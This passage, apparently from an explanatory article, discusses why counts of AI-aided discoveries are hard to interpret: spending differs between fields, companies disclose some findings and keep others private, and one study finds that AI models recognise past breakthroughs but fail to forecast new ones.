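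Spending also differs between fields. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would donate up to $100 million in credits for using its Mythos Preview model to find and fix vulnerabilities. People may also have searched harder without AI because they feared what attackers could do with AI. A higher count of discoveries can therefore reflect more spending as well as greater ability, and forecasters would need the cost per discovery to separate the two.

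Companies also have much stronger reasons to publish some discoveries than others. They usually have to tell users about a security flaw when they fix it, but they may keep a better training method secret. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made one calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. If AI companies now make many such improvements without announcing them, the acceleration won't appear in the public record. Neither will work on problems with no agreed score, including most problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

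### Whether AI can predict the next breakthrough

One study tested whether six leading AI models could predict scientific discoveries, using 4,760 real breakthroughs and only information from before a cut-off date. It concluded that the models could recognise science but not forecast it.

The distinction matters because recognising a good idea is much easier once someone has written it down. A forecaster also has to give low probabilities to plausible breakthroughs that don't happen, since a model that predicted everything would correctly predict all 4,760. So a model that can explain why CRISPR was within reach years before anyone used it for gene editing may still be unable to identify the next such opportunity or estimate how long it will go unnoticed.
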